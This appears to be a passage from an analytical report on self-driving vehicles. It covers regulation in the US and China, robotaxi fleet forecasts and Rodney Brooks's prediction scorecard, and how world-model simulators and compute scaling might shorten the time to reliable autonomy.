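In March 2026, Sidley noted that the US had no federal regulation specific to automated driving. Manufacturers certified their own vehicles as meeting general safety standards, and no federal rule required them to submit a safety case or validate a simulator before release. NHTSA mainly acts after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would extend NHTSA's authority and replace much of the current state regulation. For now, states can impose their own limits, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways in November.

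The US supported the UN rules, but they don't automatically change US law. Sidley considers it almost certain that the government won't copy the text into federal regulations, but expects the text to influence what regulators regard as credible evidence.

#### China

China helped lead the work on the global regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It has expanded automated driving at home through pilot schemes. Under a national programme that began in November 2023, manufacturers seek approval for particular models on particular roads, after simulation, track and road tests. The government approved the first two models in December 2025, and both still need a driver who can take over. Robotaxi services operate mainly under permits from individual cities, so the evidence an operator must provide can differ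 between cities.

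## Forecasts of how long the failures will last

Forecasts about self-driving can predict better world models, wider robotaxi service or proven safety. Most forecasts with dates are about robotaxi service, probably because investors want to know when the revenue will come. World-model researchers usually say which method they expect to succeed, but rarely say when.

### What companies expect by the end of 2027

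*Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (MundoNow, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told analysts in October 2026 that he saw a clear path to millions of robotaxis in the coming months. He didn't give a timetable or name any markets. At the time, Tesla's authorised driverless fleet in Texas included 811 cars, and the company had driven nearly two million miles without supervision. That fleet would have to double about ten times to reach one million cars.

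Tesla's other dates are more specific. Elluswamy expects the first customers' cars to join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that he called the main obstacles technological but thought they might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027. That is the closest Tesla comes to predicting when its technical problems will end. The prediction will be hard to check because a regulator may withhold a permit over doubts about the technology.

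Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000 in October 2026. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, takes these figures from a Semafor report that cites people familiar with the plans, so they are not a public commitment. The fleet has roughly doubled each year since May 2025, when it had 1,500 cars, but the plan requires it to grow fivefold in 14 months. Growth has also slowed since May 2026, when the flood recall already covered 3,791 vehicles.

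If Waymo meets the target and uses each car as much as before, the fleet will drive about 250 million miles a quarter instead of 50 million. It would then cover the 572 million miles in the earlier fatality example in seven months instead of nearly three years. The larger fleet would provide proof sooner, but collecting it would be no safer. A new fault that kills one person per 50 million miles would still cause three deaths on average over 150 million miles, which the fleet would drive within two months instead of nine.

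Baidu is more cautious, although its Apollo Go service runs in 28 cities and has driven 240 million km without anyone at the wheel. Wang Liang, its chief R&D architect, said in November that driverless driving had not yet reached scale, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). Wang argues that a system has to be safe, drive like a human and cope with every kind of city, and that nobody has achieved all three together.

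Baidu hopes its new world model, Apollo World, will remove much of the cost and risk of road testing. Each version of its driving software must currently drive 700,000 km with a safety operator, and without a dangerous situation, before it carries passengers. By the 3/n rule, a clean test of that length shows only that dangerous situations arise less than about once in 230,000 km. A simulator could perhaps replace this test within a few years. Neither method can measure how often the much rarer fatal failures occur, so the switch would leave that rate as uncertain as it is now.

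### How earlier forecasts turned out

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has published dated forecasts since 2018 and scores them every January. In the latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he also scores twenty forecasts about self-driving that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, which is a poor record for people with access to the best information. He picked these forecasts to illustrate the hype of the time, so they are not a fair sample of what everyone expected.

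| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; a few hundred in October 2026 |
| Musk, July 2025: unsupervised personal use of Teslas in some areas | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Cut within a month to about 60 |
| Waymo: service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Met |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | Before 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar by the start of 2025 |
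| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Before 2028 | On course |

The 2019 forecast and the size of Tesla's present fleet come from Monitorul de Galati's *Tesla promite că proprietarii îşi vor putea transforma maşinile în robotaxiuri* (2026). Tesla has both postponed and narrowed its promise. In July 2025 Musk spoke of unsupervised personal use. Under the new plan, owners would hand their cars to Tesla's network, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where the robotaxi service operates, as Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) explains.

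Waymo's promise for 2025 was easier to keep than Musk's. Waymo made it less than a year ahead and was extending a service that was already running, whereas Musk's forecasts depended on Tesla first solving a technical problem. Waymo's 20,000-car target falls between the two in difficulty. The cars already drive without anyone inside, but the company still has to deal with flooded roads and hasn't shown that it can run a fleet that large.

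Pessimists have made mistakes too. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as vindicated after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might be near. The sceptics were right about Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which shut down in December 2024, but wrong about robotaxis in general, since Waymo was operating in five US cities a year later. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's planned taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Tesla began offering rides in one that September, though only in Austin and with a small fleet.

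Brooks's record also looks better than it should because most of his forecasts say that something will happen no earlier than a given year. Such a forecast fails only if the event comes early, so choosing a distant date nearly always guarantees success. His forecast for 2032 did fail in this way, at least on an ordinary reading, though Brooks disputes this on the grounds that remote staff help Waymo's cars.

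In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) relaxed the definition for the 50-city forecast to include services with remote help, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. Brooks still expects the forecast to hold, because to refute it Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to fifty during 2027. Making the forecast easier to refute, and announcing the change in advance, is good practice that few company executives follow.

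### Better simulators or a different kind of model

The researcher Kashyap Chitta (kashyap7x) sees larger and faster video simulators as the most direct path from today's systems. OmniDreams already generates 12 frames a second on one GPU, so Chitta thinks training driving policies inside such models may be technically plausible in the near term. World Engine takes the older approach of reconstructing recorded streets and adding dangerous traffic to them. It used millions of GPU hours, yet the training it made possible changed the policy only slightly. The resulting policy drove 200 km in Shanghai without a human taking over, which is encouraging, but a policy that needs a takeover every 67 km on average could also have done this.

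The direction that most excites Chitta is a model that predicts rewards and values without generating images. It compresses the scene into a state z and learns V(z), the total reward the car can expect from there. After each step, training reduces the size of the error

δ = r + γ·V(z′) − V(z)

where r is the reward for that step, z′ is the next state, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose a collision costs 100 points and ordinary driving earns about one point a second. A model that fails to anticipate the collision then makes a very large error, even if the two bumpers cover only a few pixels. That directly addresses the weakness of image losses, which barely register such a detail. But the model still needs to encounter collisions in its training data, or it will learn that dangerous states are worth as much as safe ones.

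Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called predicting pixels a false problem in a talk at the ECCV computer-vision conference, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). He argues that a model forced to reproduce every pixel wastes capacity on lighting, texture and other details that don't affect decisions. He instead proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of what comes next.

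*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* partly disagrees. It accepts that exact pixels shouldn't be the final goal, but values reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed description has lost. If a model can't redraw a cyclist, for instance, the cyclist may be missing from its internal state. The paper concludes that only experiments can show how much reconstruction matters.

The same article sets out a three-stage roadmap. A model would first learn from video, 3D structure, actions and other signals together. It would then compress them into one physical state, from which separate decoders could produce images, forces or plans. Finally, developers would scale this up into a general interactive simulator. The roadmap has no dates, and it leaves open whether physical prediction will improve with scale as language models have. The team writes that several existing remedies for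 accumulating errors help, but none eliminates the problem.

LeCun and the developers of video simulators disagree less than it seems, because they want the models for different purposes. Choosing between two paths requires a car to predict which one is dangerous, which may not require a picture. Testing a policy that takes camera images does require pictures, so a developer who abandoned pixel prediction would have no simulator for it. Models that use a different method can also benefit from scaling. Meta's RoboJEPA predicts features instead of images, and its error still fell with compute towards a fitted floor.

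Waymo's choices suggest that it doesn't expect scale alone to be enough. It says its larger models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, yet it keeps laser scanners, detailed maps and a separate layer that checks every planned path. Its simulator relies on general video pretraining, but the announcement included no benchmark results, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

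### How soon compute could halve the removable loss

Valeo's fitted curve allows a rough projection. Halving the removable part of the loss takes 89 times as much compute. If compute grows g-fold a year, the time this takes is

T = ln 89 / ln g

With 4.5-fold growth a year, T is three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in October 2025 that the data centres then being built would multiply the world's available AI compute by ten in a year or two, and perhaps by more than 100 by the end of the decade.

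| Assumption | Growth per year | Time to grow 89-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in one year | 10 | 1.9 years |
| Illustrative rate | 4.5 | 3.0 years |
| Tenfold in two years | 3.2 | 3.9 years |
| 100-fold from October 2025 to the end of 2030 | 2.4 | 5.1 years |

These projections assume that compute for driving world models grows in step with the world's total. They are probably too slow for a large company, because Valeo's run was small. It took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, and the first halving would take 89 times that, or 1.2 × 10²³. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 GPUs could finish the larger run in under four days. A second halving would take 10,000 GPUs about a month, so a company with that many wouldn't have to wait for compute to grow.

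Other limits would matter sooner. Larger models need more varied footage, and Valeo's largest run already performed worse than its scaling curve predicted. A model with ten times as many parameters also takes roughly ten times as much computation to generate each frame, which is a serious drawback for a simulator that has to run millions of scenes. Halving the part of the loss that scaling can remove lowers the total loss by only 15%, and nobody has measured how many vanishing cyclists or missing collisions that reduction would prevent.

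### Why the curve may be the wrong guide

A scaling law describes one method, and researchers keep changing the method. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of m each year, the formula becomes

T = ln 89 / (ln g + ln m)

With a g of 4.5 and an m of 3, the wait falls from three years to 1.7. This m is only an example, because no study has measured it for driving video. A single improvement can be much larger. In the Rubik's cube experiment by Guo and colleagues, predicting the sticker colours explicitly reduced the compute needed about 30-fold, equivalent to more than two years of growth at the 4.5-fold rate. A new method can also lower the floor, in which case a forecast based on the old curve gets both the endpoint and the date wrong.

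Language models show how such a forecast can fail. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only about 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. It attributed the difference partly to the earlier paper's use of one learning-rate schedule for all its models. The 2022 paper's own model, Chinchilla, performed better than an earlier one, Gopher, using about the same compute, a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training text. Anyone who had planned from the 2020 curves would have underestimated what that much compute could achieve.

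Research on driving video could produce similar improvements, particularly if AI systems take over more of the work, since they could test new losses, compressors and ways of feeding in the planned path without waiting for engineers. But part of the loss on driving video comes from details such as moving leaves and from drivers' choices, which even a better method may not be able to predict. Automated research also can't speed up some data collection. A team that needs to know how drivers react when a robotaxi cuts in late still needs recordings of enough of those encounters, and they take as long to collect as before.

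Even a much faster fall would be a fall in average loss, which says little about whether the models still leave collisions out.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, forecasts slower progress, based on failures instead of loss. In the interview with Patel, he described progress as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy recalls taking a perfect demonstration drive in an early Waymo around 2014 and thinking that the product was close. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there, and says that more remain.

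That is one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years. It is a rough recollection, and Karpathy doesn't say whether the nines count drives, miles or decisions. It can still be compared with what compute alone would bring. If failures fell in proportion to C^(−b), the time per nine would be

T₉ = ln 10 / (b · ln g)

If failures fell only as fast as the removable part of Valeo's loss, b would be 0.154, and with compute growing 4.5-fold a year, each nine would take about ten years. Gaining a nine every two years would require a b of about 0.77. So either failures fall much faster than the loss, or most of Tesla's progress came from better methods, selected data and engineers fixing particular problems. Karpathy's description of "pockets of behavior that need patching" suggests that the engineers' fixes mattered a good deal.

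Given the long-tail arithmetic, the assumption that each nine takes the same amount of work looks optimistic. With an s of 2, cutting the share of unseen hazards by a factor of ten takes 100 times as much driving. A fleet whose mileage grew fivefold every year would need nearly three years to do that, or more than four with an s of 1.5. No fleet can keep growing at that rate for long, so later nines would take longer than earlier ones unless the cars got better at handling hazards they had never met.

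Patel objects in the interview that much of the past decade went into basic perception and common sense, which general AI models may now supply from the start. If so, the remaining nines would take less time than the history of self-driving suggests, and moving to a new city would be hard but would not take ten years. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because those models still make mistakes and have gaps of their own. With its simulator, Waymo faces the same question of how much a model can learn from general video about rare events on the road. The physics experiments described earlier give Patel some support, but so far only for simple scenes.

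### Disagreements about facts and about words

Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether driver assistance can gradually be turned into full self-driving. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls this idea a "false summit". Tesla is attempting it, and Karpathy considers Tesla's approach more scalable than Waymo's, which relies on more sensors. Driverless mileage will eventually settle the question, but Tesla doesn't yet have enough. Average human drivers would have about three crashes in which an airbag deployed in two million miles on the streets where Waymo operates. Even if Tesla's cars had no such crashes over that distance, the record would barely show that they do better than human drivers, and they mostly drive at low speeds.

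Other disputes are largely about what counts as solving self-driving. Waymo had solved it by the start of 2025 if the standard is that a paying passenger can ride across San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Brooks originally meant that no remote worker ever has to help, which nobody has achieved. Karpathy means self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence, and he doesn't think that is near. Forecasters who agree on every fact about Waymo's service could therefore still give dates decades apart.

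None of these definitions requires a better world model. Waymo could reach 20,000 cars with a simulator that still leaves out collisions if its road tests, track tests and onboard checks caught the resulting mistakes. Even a nearly perfect simulator would not enlarge the fleet if the service lost money or regulators refused permits. Meeting a fleet target is therefore only weak evidence that the failures of world models have gone away.

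Forecasts would be easier to compare if people attached probabilities to events that an outsider could check. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 2018 forecast of a 5% chance of a service like Waymo's before 2032 would score 0.90, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. For world models, a useful question might be whether, by the end of 2028, any developer will publish a test in which its simulator reproduces at least 90% of a set of real crashes that it never trained on, while adding a false crash to fewer than 1 in 1,000 near misses. Nobody quoted here has given a probability for an event like that.
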